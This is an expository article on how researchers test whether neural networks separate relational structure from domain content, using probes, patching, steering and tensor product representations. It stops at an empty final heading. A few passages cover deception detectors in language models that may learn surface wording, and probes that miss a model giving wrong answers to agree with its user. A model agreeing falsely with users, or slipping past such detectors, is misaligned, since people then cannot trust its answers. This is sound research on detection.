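# Separating relational structure from subject matter in neural networks

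## What is the difference between relational structure and subject matter?

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. What it learns usually mixes relational structure with subject matter. Relational structure is the pattern of how things relate to one another, whatever those things are. Subject matter, or domain content, is the particular words, entities and topics in which that pattern appears. Cognitive scientists were already debating in the 1980s whether networks keep the two apart, and researchers now ask the same question about large language models, whose internal workings they can inspect.

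Take two facts. A parasite depends on its host, and a subsidiary depends on its parent company. Tapeworms and subsidiaries have almost nothing else in common. Still, someone who knows that the worm starves when its host dies can guess what happens to a subsidiary when the parent stops paying its bills, and the guess needs no knowledge of worms. It rests on the one thing the two cases share, which is that A depends on B and B does not depend on A. (Real companies are messier, and some parents live off the profits of a single subsidiary. The example assumes the plain case.)

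### Relations, roles and fillers

The psychology of analogy offers a workable way to distinguish relational structure from subject matter. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) separates attributes, which describe one thing, as in LARGE(x), from relations, which connect two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). On her theory, a person who understands an analogy pairs the objects of a familiar domain with those of a new one, discards the attributes and tries to keep the relations. People told that the atom is like the solar system infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun.

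In this notation the running example reads DEPENDS-ON(parasite, host) and DEPENDS-ON(subsidiary, parent). Two domains have the same structure when one can pair off their objects so that a relation holds between two objects in one domain exactly when it holds between their partners in the other. Pairing the parasite with the subsidiary and the host with the parent passes this test. Pairing the parasite with the parent fails it, because the order inside the brackets matters. An asymmetric relation is one that can hold from A to B without holding from B to A. (Logicians reserve the word for relations that never run both ways, such as "is taller than". Dependence sometimes does run both ways, as between figs and the wasps that pollinate them, so the looser sense is the useful one.)

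A role is a place in a relation, and a filler is whatever occupies it. In "the parasite depends on the host", the parasite fills the role of dependent and the host fills the role of provider. Binding means recording which filler occupies which role. Without binding, a system that registers only "red, green, apple, pear" cannot distinguish a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear, an example given in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). Similarly, a system that registers only "parasite, host, dependence" cannot distinguish a parasite that depends on a host from a host that depends on a parasite. This confusion is serious when the relation is asymmetric, because one of the two readings is then false.

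The distinction between structure and content is less firm than the notation suggests. "Hotter than" is a relation that holds between the sun and a planet, yet people do not carry it over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. People do carry over "more massive than" because it helps to explain what revolves around what. She also assumed that a relation carries over as an identical match, which is a problem for the running example. A tapeworm depends on its host for nutrients, while a subsidiary depends on its parent for capital. These count as the same relation only after some abstraction, which a network may or may not have performed.

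### What a network is made of

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple adjustment, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result. Training sets the weights, which in an ordinary network then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the units compute for a particular input. An ordinary network therefore applies the same weights to the parasite sentence and the subsidiary sentence but produces different activations.

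Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a kind of network called a transformer. It cuts text into words or pieces of words and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to that vector:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block is a set of units that works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. To update the position of "host", a head multiplies the vector there by one table of weights to get a "query", and multiplies the vector at each position it can draw on by another table to get a "key". It then scores each key by taking its inner product with the query, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The head converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses them to blend a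 third set of vectors, the "values", into what it writes at "host". This way, information about the parasite can reach the host's position.

The separate tables for queries and keys let a transformer represent asymmetric relations, such as a parasite's dependence on its host. If a network encoded both with the same function φ, the inner product of φ(parasite) and φ(host) would be the same in either order, so the score could not show which one depends on the other. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, point out that two separate encoders remove this limit. A transformer computes its queries and keys with two such encoders.

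A circuit consists of components, such as heads and MLP blocks, and the flow of information between them, which together carry out an identifiable computation. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

People in that field often describe a concept as a direction in activation space. In a network with only two units, every activation is a point on a plane. If the direction for "dependence" is (0.6, 0.8), the inner product measures how much dependence the activation (3, 1) contains: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activation pushes the network towards the concept. Real models use thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. Directions are more useful than single units because one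 unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They add that a direction that works may be only one of several places where a model represents the concept.

### The quarrel over connectionism

Connectionism is the attempt to model the mind as a network of simple units. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argued that thought needs a kind of structure that such networks lack. In their own view, which they called Classical and which resembles ordinary computing, mental representations have parts, and mental operations respond to how those parts fit together. A Classical machine can derive P from any expression of the form P&Q, whether P is about worms, companies or anything else, and even when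 P is itself long and complicated.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was what they called systematicity. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might understand only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it likely that animals lack such gaps too, so that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. We would expect this if a mind builds both thoughts from the same parts. In a network with one unit for each whole thought, it would be a coincidence. The unit labelled "A&B" may excite the unit labelled "A", but it does not contain A, and the label has no effect on how the network runs.

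Fodor and Pylyshyn considered and rejected fixing this by giving the network a unit for each thing in each role, such as "John-agent". An indivisible "John-agent" unit is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", so a network could easily have "John-agent" without "John-patient". Similarly, in the running example, a unit for "parasite as dependent" and a unit for "subsidiary as dependent" would share only a word in their labels, so whatever the network learned about one would not help with the other.

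They did accept that networks might be the hardware on which a Classical mind runs, but connectionists wanted a larger role for them. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations, so the disagreement could not really be about whether to have them. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that the reasoning against networks was flawed. Everyone in the debate accepted that a network can implement a general-purpose computer, which can handle structured expressions. The argument against networks makes no exception for such a network, so if it worked, it would also prove that this network cannot handle structured expressions, which is false.

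Chalmers attributed the error to generalizing from networks with one fixed unit per concept to all networks. With fixed units, switching on "girl", "loves" and "John" produces the same state whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John. A distributed representation spreads a concept over many units, so the pattern for "John" can vary with the word's place in the sentence. Several models of the time worked this way, including Paul Smolensky's vector scheme for binding, which represents a concept with different units depending on what it is bound to.

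This seems to refute the claim that networks cannot have structure. But it does not show that ordinary training produces structure, and Chalmers conceded that the standard early networks did not exploit the possibility. In 2020, Greff and colleagues still blamed the poor generalisation of neural networks on their inability to bind information flexibly. Three years later, Webb and colleagues cited large language models that solved various analogy problems as well as college students, although the models had needed far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They favoured networks whose designers enforce the separation of structure from subject matter, for instance by keeping roles and fillers in different pathways.

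Chalmers also addressed the objection that a network might encode structure without being able to use it. He reported experiments in which networks operated directly on distributed representations in ways that respected their structure. The objection is still worth raising about any particular network.

### Information, computation and weights

The claim that a network separates structure from content can be about its activations, its circuits or its weights. A claim about activations means that the same method can recover who depends on whom from them, whatever the topic. A claim about a circuit means that the same components work out the dependence in text about tapeworms and in text about subsidiaries. A claim about weights means that some weights are used for the pattern of dependence and others for the vocabulary.

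A toy network shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false. Let *s* be 1 when the first thing named in a sentence depends on the second, and 0 when the second depends on the first. Let *b* be 1 when the topic is biology and 0 when it is business.

Suppose first that the activations hold *s* and *b* as two separate numbers. The information could hardly be cleaner. The next layer has to report *s*, and it does so with two units:

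- a biology unit, max(0, *s* + *b* − 1), which equals *s* when the topic is biology and 0 otherwise
- a business unit, max(0, *s* − *b*), which equals *s* when the topic is business and 0 otherwise

The two always add up to *s*, so the network always gives the right answer. Deleting the biology unit, however, makes the network output 0 for every sentence about parasites, while its answers about subsidiaries stay correct. The network has learned dependence twice, once for each subject, which was not apparent from its tidy activations.

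Even when each weight carries only structure or only subject matter, a unit's activation can mix the two. If one weight carries *s*, the direction of dependence, into a unit and another carries *b*, the subject matter, into the same unit, the activation is *s* + *b*. A value of 1 could then come from "the subsidiary depends on its parent" or from "the host feeds its parasite". A later layer that receives only this number cannot recover the direction of dependence.

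The weights can also be the only place where the two are mixed. Let two units hold *x* = *s* + *b* and *y* = *s* − *b*. Half of *x* + *y* gives back *s*, and half of *x* − *y* gives back *b*, so each quantity has its own direction. Now let the next layer double *s* and leave *b* alone. Written in terms of the units, that is

*x*′ = 1.5*x* + 0.5*y*

*y*′ = 0.5*x* + 1.5*y*

The output structural value depends only on the input structural value. Yet none of the four weights belongs to structure or to content. Raising the first one from 1.5 to 1.7 changes the structural value to 2.1*s* + 0.1*b*, which varies with the topic. One can still rewrite the four weights as the sum of a set that acts on *s* and a set that acts on *b*. Parameter decomposition tries to find such sums in real networks, where nobody knows the components in advance.

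Barez and colleagues likewise distinguish what can be decoded from a real model's activations from the mechanism that produces a behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations, shows that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how the output responds. Even a mechanism that passes such tests may not allow reliable control over the behaviour.

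Much of the practical interest in separating relational structure from subject matter comes from detectors. Suppose a developer trains a probe to recognise deception, using conversations about insurance claims. The developer hopes the probe has learned a relation in which one party leads another to believe something the first knows to be false. It may instead have learned the way people talk when they overstate the value of a stolen bicycle. Either probe would do well on more insurance conversations, but only one that had learned the relation would be useful on a falsified laboratory report. The same problem arises when a detector of dependence is trained on parasites and then applied to companies. The people who deploy a detector cannot list every subject it will be used on, so its value depends on how well it works on subject matter absent from its training data.

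## How would one show that a component carries the pattern and not the vocabulary?

To find out whether a detector trained on parasites has learned the dependence or the parasites, researchers need data in which every structure appears in every domain. The smallest crossed design of this kind has two structures, two domains and four kinds of sentence:

- forward, biology: "The parasite depends on its host"
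- reverse, biology: "The host feeds its parasite"
- forward, business: "The subsidiary depends on its parent company"
- reverse, business: "The parent company funds its subsidiary"

In forward sentences the first thing named depends on the second, and in reverse sentences the second depends on the first. A researcher writes many sentences for each combination of structure *s* (forward or reverse) and domain *c*, runs them through the network, and records the activation at the same layer and position each time. Averaging the activations for each combination gives one vector h(*s*, *c*).

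### Dividing an activation into four terms

Each of these vectors is a sum:

h(*s*, *c*) = μ + α(*s*) + β(*c*) + γ(*s*, *c*)

The overall mean μ is the average of all four vectors. The structure effect α(*s*) is the average of the vectors with structure *s*, minus μ. The content effect β(*c*) is the average of the vectors from domain *c*, minus μ. The interaction term γ(*s*, *c*) is what remains of each vector after subtracting the other three terms. Statisticians call this decomposition an analysis of variance. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models and emphasises that it is an exact identity. Because it holds for any activations, the evidence about separability comes from the sizes of the terms.

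If γ is zero in every cell, changing a forward sentence to a reverse one shifts the activation by the same vector in biology and in business, and the four activation vectors form a parallelogram. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) points out that this requires the two differences to be equal, not just similar in direction. If γ is large, the effect of reversing the relation depends on the topic. If α is zero, the two domains share no structure effect, even if the network distinguishes forward from reverse sentences well within each.

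Two invented examples use a single coordinate of the activation, which could be one unit or the inner product with one direction. Each value is the sum of the mean, structure, content and interaction terms, in that order.

| Sentence | No interaction | Large interaction |
|---|---|---|
| forward, biology | 3 = 3 + 1 − 1 + 0 | 4 = 3 + 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 |
| reverse, biology | 1 = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1.5 |
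| forward, business | 5 = 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 | 3 = 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 |
| reverse, business | 3 = 3 − 1 + 1 + 0 | 5 = 3 − 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 |

Without interaction, forward exceeds reverse by 2 in both domains. A probe trained on biology to label the higher of two values as forward will also classify the business sentences correctly. A probe with a fixed cut-off at 2, halfway between the biology values, would label both business sentences forward, because the business values are all 2 higher. Subtracting each domain's average before setting the cut-off solves this.

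With the large interaction, the average squared distance from the mean is 3.5, of which structure contributes 0.25, content 1 and the interaction 2.25, or about 64%. The forward sentence has the higher value in biology (4 against 0) but the lower value in business (3 against 5), so a probe fitted on biology gets the order backwards in business. This happens because the interaction (1.5) is larger than the structure effect (0.5). If the interaction were below 0.5, the order would be the same in both subjects.

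Another check is to predict the fourth value from the other three. Adding the biology change to the value for the forward business sentence gives 5 + (1 − 3) = 3 in the first example, which is correct. In the second example it gives 3 + (0 − 4) = −1, but the true value is 5. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) similarly measures how well sums of parts fit a set of embeddings and then whether the sums generalise.

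In real data, chance features of the particular sentences inflate the measured size of every term. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the observations into two halves, decomposes each half separately and takes the inner product of the two estimates of each term, so that noise differing between the halves tends to cancel. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) compares the interaction with the variation among paraphrases of the same item.

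Even a genuine interaction can be trivial. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. In some of these languages, the effects of a word and its grammatical class simply added up, but networks whose units replace negative values with zero still formed an interaction. It was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but its median share in the widest networks was only about 0.6%.

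The terms also depend on the choice of domains. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) notes that a centred decomposition fixes each effect only relative to the other values in the design. Adding software as a third domain would therefore change the averages and, with them, the structure effect.

The interaction term measures entanglement of structure with content only when the design crosses the two, so a large interaction is not always a sign of contamination. Arora and colleagues gave models prompts in which an event runs from, for example, January to March, and the model has to find the month that lies equally far after May. The gap between the first two months is not a property of either month alone, so in a design that varies the months independently, it can only appear in their interaction. A design that crossed first nouns with second nouns would likewise put the relation of dependence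 in the interaction term.

### Training a probe in one domain and testing it in another

The most direct test is to fit a linear probe on the biology sentences alone, score the business sentences with its weights frozen, then swap the domains and repeat. The weights are fitted so that their inner product with an activation is high for forward sentences and low for reverse ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen forward sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen reverse one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means guessing, and anything well below 0.5 means the probe has the order backwards. Because AUROC depends only on order within the test set, it is not affected by the shift that made the fixed cut-off fail.

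Ordinary probe testing is much more lenient, because the training data include sentences from every cell. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys whose task switched between two sets of rules without warning. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, shortly after the animal saw a picture, an ordinary decoder identified the current rules about 90% of the time, but a decoder trained on some kinds of trial and tested on the others did no better than chance. The researchers called the score on this stricter test, averaged over all ways of choosing the training conditions, cross-condition generalisation performance.

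Bernardi and colleagues found the same gap in an artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large (above 4) or small. A linear decoder could recover all 35 ways of dividing the eight digits into two groups of four from the network's last hidden layer, with accuracy close to 1, even when the grouping was meaningless. Only odd/even and large/small carried over to digits that the decoder had not seen. A flat boundary can separate almost any grouping of a few clusters of points scattered in a high-dimensional space. To set a fair chance level, they therefore moved the clusters to random positions, kept their overall spread, and recomputed the score.

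They also introduced the parallelism score, which requires no decoder. It is the cosine of the angle between the reverse-to-forward vector in one domain and the corresponding vector in the other. With more conditions, it is the average cosine over pairs of such vectors, using the matching of conditions that gives the highest average. High parallelism usually goes with good transfer but does not guarantee it. Transfer can still fail if the business sentences lie so close together that noise obscures the difference between them, or if the content effect points partly along the structure direction, as it did in the first example.

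Transfer can also be good when parallelism is modest. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, had models infer which of two hidden rules governed their responses to nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq". In sessions where the models succeeded, ordinary decoding of the rule reached 0.86 and transfer to other nonsense words reached 0.85, although the parallelism score was only 0.50.

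Failed transfer is harder to interpret than successful transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect falsehood in several domains. In one domain, the user had told the model to play a dishonest person, and they labeled true statements as lies because those statements defied the instruction. A probe trained on that domain had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths and falsehoods, but a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

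A small addition to the second example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the activation has another coordinate, equal to 1 for forward sentences and 0 for reverse ones in both domains. A probe trained on biology will tend to rely on the original coordinate, where the gap is 4, and will fail on business. A probe trained on both domains can ignore that coordinate and use the new one. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports something similar. The directions its probes weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while the directions that transferred seemed more abstract.

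### Comparing every pair of activations

Representational similarity analysis looks at the arrangement of all the activations at once. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) applied it to 1,050 prompts that crossed seven relations, such as "opposite of" and "cause of", with three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple choice. For each attention head, they made a table of the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They made a second table with a 1 for each pair that shared a relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables, which is high if prompts with the same relation produce similar outputs despite differences in format. Marking pairs that share a format instead gives a score for format.

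The method counts every difference between activations, including differences in content, so it can miss structure that a probe would find. In the first example, with distance as the measure of similarity, the two pairs of sentences that share a direction of dependence are each 2 apart, and the four pairs that do not are 2, 0, 4 and 2 apart. The rank correlation with structure is therefore zero, although a probe can order the sentences correctly in both domains. A high score is more informative, but like a good probe result, it does not show whether the network uses the information.

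### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a component to produce its answer. Opiełka and colleagues paired clean prompts, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", with corrupted ones, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". They replaced a head's output in a corrupted run with its average output over clean prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose.

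One test is to patch across domains. A researcher could store a component's output on "The parasite depends on its host" and insert it while the network processes "The parent company funds its subsidiary. The one that needs the other is the". Without the patch, the network should continue with "subsidiary". If the component carries only the direction of dependence, from the first thing named to the second, the answer should change to "parent company". If the answer is "parasite", the component carries vocabulary as well. Invented names would work better than real ones, since a network may already have learned which of a parent and a subsidiary usually needs the other.

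If patching a component changes the answer, the component's output can affect behaviour. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it can't, because other components may supply the same information. Patching and similarity analysis can also pick out different components. In all four models that Opiełka and colleagues studied, none of the five heads with the largest patching effects were among the five that best grouped prompts by relation.

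Steering adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing part of it. A simple way to get the vector is to subtract the average reverse activation from the average forward one. In the first example, the biology vector is +2, and adding it to the reverse business value of 3 gives 5, the forward business value. In the second, the biology vector is +4, and adding it to the reverse business value of 5 gives 9, but the forward business value is 3.

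The side effects of steering are worth checking. Opiełka and colleagues found that one vector for "opposite of", taken from multiple-choice prompts, mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Even successful steering is ambiguous, because a strong enough intervention may work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. A direction can also be easy to read but useless for steering, as Ying and colleagues found with their most general truth direction.

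A stricter test removes the structure part and the content part one at a time. Removing the structure part should leave the network unable to identify which thing depends on which in either domain, but still able to identify what the sentences are about. Removing the content part should have the opposite effect. The test needs both removals because crude damage to the network would also make it fail to identify dependence.

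A researcher deletes a direction of length one by subtracting the activation's component along it. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 1) have an inner product of 2.6, so the deletion leaves (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), whose inner product with the direction is zero. The same information often remains in other directions, so Ying and colleagues fit a probe, delete its direction, fit a new probe to what is left, and so on.

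Arora and colleagues removed whole terms of the decomposition. In the middle layers of one model, subtracting the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy. Subtracting the interaction between either of those months and the third made little difference, although these terms also had a tidy geometry. They also tried keeping only the overall mean and one interaction. Since later layers can rebuild lost information from earlier words in the prompt, they compared this with keeping the mean alone.

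What one measures after a removal also matters. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, deleted and injected features associated with relations such as "dog is a kind of animal", then recorded the effect on a probe's classification. They say that this does not establish an effect on the words the model produces.

### How test data mislead

The four sentences about parasites and subsidiaries would make a poor test. Both forward sentences contain "depends on" and neither reverse sentence does, so a probe that only detected the phrase would transfer perfectly. Adding "The host is what its parasite depends on" to the reverse set would help. The provider is also bigger than the dependent in both domains, so a probe for relative size would also pass. A better set would include a whale that depends on krill and a bank that depends on a small software supplier.

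A probe can score very well across domains because the examples share wording. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe that scored a perfect 1.000 in all six transfers between domains, but cautions that the probe may have learned the surface structure of a common template.

Uneven numbers of sentences across topics and directions cause a related problem. If 90% of the biology sentences are forward and 90% of the business sentences are reverse, a probe that detects only the topic will be right about direction 90% of the time. Using equal numbers of sentences for each combination of topic and direction removes this shortcut.

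A researcher can also mistakenly credit the network with work done by the probe. In the second example, a flexible nonlinear probe with access to the topic could learn that high values mean forward in biology and reverse in business. It would always be right, but the rule reconciling the two domains would be in the probe rather than the network. Linear probes are less able to do this, but they can still memorise words. A probe may learn that "host" usually names the provider, or that "animal" is usually the more general term, without detecting how either word relates to another. To guard against this, Diera and Scherp used different words for training and testing, and included pairs of unrelated words.

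Testing on only a few domains leaves other explanations open, because any two domains are bound to share something besides the relation of interest. Ying and colleagues found that their probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. This did not show that the probes detected falsehood in general, because they did little better than guessing when a model gave a wrong answer to agree with its user.

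## How can one vector hold both the roles and the things that fill them?

A network could store a fact about a parasite and its host by adding their two vectors. If "parasite" is (1, 0) and "host" is (0, 1), then "the parasite depends on the host" and "the host depends on the parasite" both become (1, 1), because addition gives the same result in either order. Adding a third vector for "depends on" would not help, since both sums would include it. This is the same confusion as with the red apple and the green pear, which Greff and colleagues call by an older name, the superposition catastrophe.

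When a pair is stored as the sum of two vectors, subtracting one leaves exactly the other, as Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) point out in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*. Subtracting "host" from the sum of "host" and "parasite" gives back "parasite". This works badly with several pairs. If the sum also contains a subsidiary and its parent company, subtracting "host" leaves a mixture of the parasite and the two companies. Even with one pair, subtraction recovers the host's partner but not the partner's role.

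### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's tensor product representation (1990) solves this by giving each role its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products form a table, written filler ⊗ role, with a row for each number in the filler's vector and a column for each number in the role's vector. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole fact.

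Let *a* = (1, 0) be the parasite, *b* = (0, 1) the host, *d* = (1, 0) the role of dependent and *p* = (0, 1) the role of provider. Then:

- "*a* depends on *b*" is *a* ⊗ *d* + *b* ⊗ *p*, a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- "*b* depends on *a*" is *b* ⊗ *d* + *a* ⊗ *p*, a table with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

The first table is the identity matrix, and the second has its ones off the diagonal.

To read a filler back out, one multiplies the table by a suitable vector *u*. Multiplying *a* ⊗ *d* by *u* gives *a* times the inner product of *d* and *u*, so for the whole fact

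(*a* ⊗ *d* + *b* ⊗ *p*)*u* = *a*(*d* · *u*) + *b*(*p* · *u*)

If *d* · *u* is 1 and *p* · *u* is 0, the result is *a*, the dependent. In the example, *u* is *d*, but this doesn't work when the role vectors are not orthogonal. If *d* = (1, 0) and *p* = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, −0.75) reads out the dependent, since its inner product with *d* is 1 and with *p* is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

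This partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, who objected that a unit for "John-agent" is no more closely related to "John-patient" than to anything else. As plain lists of numbers, *a* ⊗ *d* and *a* ⊗ *p* are also unrelated, with an inner product of zero, but both contain *a*. A network that reads out either role gets the same *a*, so whatever it has learned about parasites applies in both roles. This answer works only if later layers read the roles out.

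In this scheme, binding two vectors of *N* numbers each produces *N*² numbers. Holographic binding, a later scheme, compresses the result to *N* numbers, but its readout is noisy. Hiratani and Sompolinsky calculate that with a single pair of random vectors, the mean squared error is half the variance of the vectors themselves. They searched numerically for a better rule of the same size and reduced that to a fifth.

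### A shared factor without a shared direction

Subtracting the second table in the example from the first gives

(*a* ⊗ *d* + *b* ⊗ *p*) − (*b* ⊗ *d* + *a* ⊗ *p*) = (*a* − *b*) ⊗ (*d* − *p*)

which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Adding this table to "the host depends on the parasite" turns it into "the parasite depends on the host".

A second pair needs longer filler vectors. Let the parasite be (1, 0, 0, 0), the host (0, 1, 0, 0), the subsidiary *s* = (0, 0, 1, 0) and the parent company *c* = (0, 0, 0, 1). The table that reverses the dependence between the companies is (*s* − *c*) ⊗ (*d* − *p*). The inner product of two tensor products is the product of the inner products of their parts, so here it is

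[(*a* − *b*) · (*s* − *c*)] × [(*d* − *p*) · (*d* − *p*)] = 0 × 2 = 0

The two tables are at right angles as directions in activation space, even though both contain the same pattern of dependence, *d* − *p*, as a factor.

This causes problems for methods that look for directions. A probe that uses the parasite table as its direction scores both versions of the company fact as zero. Steering also fails. Adding the parasite table to "the parent company depends on the subsidiary" and reading out the dependent gives *c* + *a* − *b*, a parent company with some parasite added and some host removed. In a design that crossed the direction of dependence with the two pairs, the interaction term would be as large as the structure effect, even though the code applies the same rule to both pairs.

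The sum of the two reversing tables is a single direction that gets both pairs right, but only because it lists the parasite and the subsidiary as dependents and the other two as providers. It would give the wrong answer about a parasite that has parasites of its own, as many do. The problem remains when the filler vectors overlap, because exchanging *a* and *b* always reverses the sign of (*a* − *b*) ⊗ (*d* − *p*). A direction that scores "*a* depends on *b*" above "*b* depends on *a*" does so by treating *a* as a typical dependent, so no single direction can identify which filler depends on the other for all fillers.

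A network can still use the arrow by multiplying. It can read out the dependent and compare the result with whichever thing the question is about.

### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks store information in something like this form. Their instrument, the Tensor Product Encoder, receives a list of filler-role pairs and computes

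activation = *W* × (sum of filler ⊗ role, written out as one long list) + constant

It learns the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix *W* and the constant to match the activations of a frozen network.

Zhang and McCoy began with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, trained to copy or reverse six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The tokens were the fillers, and their positions were the roles. On average, the encoder reproduced about 94% of the variation in the activations (an *R*² of 0.94). When they replaced the real activation with the encoder's approximation, the rest of the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time.

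Zhang and McCoy then tested sentences of the form "the carpenter will see the magician", using 77 occupations and five verbs, with roles for subject, verb and object. For three embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, *R*² was 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. For three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, they used the activation at the full stop, and *R*² was 0.71, 0.64 and 0.74. They suggest that the fit is worse for the language models because these models weren't trained to summarise the sentence in that activation.

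From such fits they could derive several standard tools of interpretability without training them separately. One is the analogy by subtraction. Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject should shift the activation by *W* applied to (lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject, whatever the verb and object are, because everything else cancels. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the shifts for matching replacements had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, and the calculated shifts matched the real ones at 0.94. (Replacing one filler gives a constant shift. Exchanging two fillers, as in the parasite example, gives one that depends on both.)

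A linear probe can be built from the readout rule by approximately undoing *W*, reading out a role and comparing the result with each filler vector. On Qwen3-8B, a probe built this way identified the subject correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a trained probe. On ModernBERT, the figures were 90% and 99%. The built probes also tended to fail where trained probes failed. For one type of recurrent network trained to reverse sequences, the trained probe recovered the first token only 59% of the time and the built one 57%, but with the encoder's approximation the network still reversed 99.96% of sequences correctly, so the linear probes had missed information that the network could use.

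In a last, causal test, Zhang and McCoy gave three language models a sentence about a linguist seeing a student and asked them to complete "the student will be seen by the". They used the encoder to calculate how the activation would change if the subject were different, such as an actor, and patched in that change instead of an activation from a run with the other subject. Across layers and positions, the effects of the calculated patches correlated with those of real patches at 0.9998 or above in all three models.

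These results are impressive, but the ordinary fit says little about whether a network uses the same filler in different roles. One can rewrite the encoder's formula with a separate matrix for each role:

activation = *W*(subject) × subject + *W*(verb) × verb + *W*(object) × object + constant

Because there are only 82 words and each filler vector has 128 or 256 numbers, each matrix can map each word to any vector. The encoder would fit just as well if the vectors for "chef" as subject and "chef" as object were unrelated. A high *R*² therefore shows that the contributions of the three words add up, but not that a word's vectors in different roles are related. The calculated patches changed only the subject, so they do not test this either.

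Zhang and McCoy ran a better test of whether the models reuse fillers across roles. While fitting the encoder to the embedding models, they kept seven occupations out of the subject position and seven others out of the object position, then tested the encoder on the missing combinations. Average *R*² was 0.95, compared with 0.97 on familiar combinations. This supports reuse across roles, though in about 95% of the test sentences only one of the three words was in an unfamiliar role. A similar test on the token sequences gave 94% correct outputs on average and 82% in the worst case.

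The method is also limited by its roles, which Zhang and McCoy specified in advance. The sentences all fitted one template, with the subject as the second word, so the fit cannot show whether the models represent a grammatical role or a position in the sentence. It also cannot show whether they represent dependence, which can stay the same when the subject changes. The parasite is the dependent in both "the parasite depends on its host" and "the host feeds its parasite", but it is the subject only in the first. One could fit one encoder with subject and object as roles and another with dependent and provider, and compare how well they predict new sentences.

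The fitted vectors are also not unique. Multiplying every role vector by an invertible matrix and adjusting *W* to compensate leaves the predicted activations unchanged, and the same is true for fillers. So the angle between the fitted vectors for "subject" and "object" has no meaning by itself, and the (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the worked example are a choice of coordinates. Hiratani and Sompolinsky note a similar freedom in the binding rules they study. Undoing *W* is also difficult. For one recurrent network, it meant recovering 4,096 numbers from 256, which Zhang and McCoy did by damping the unstable part of the calculation. They say they have no principled explanation of why the damping works.

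### Slots and references

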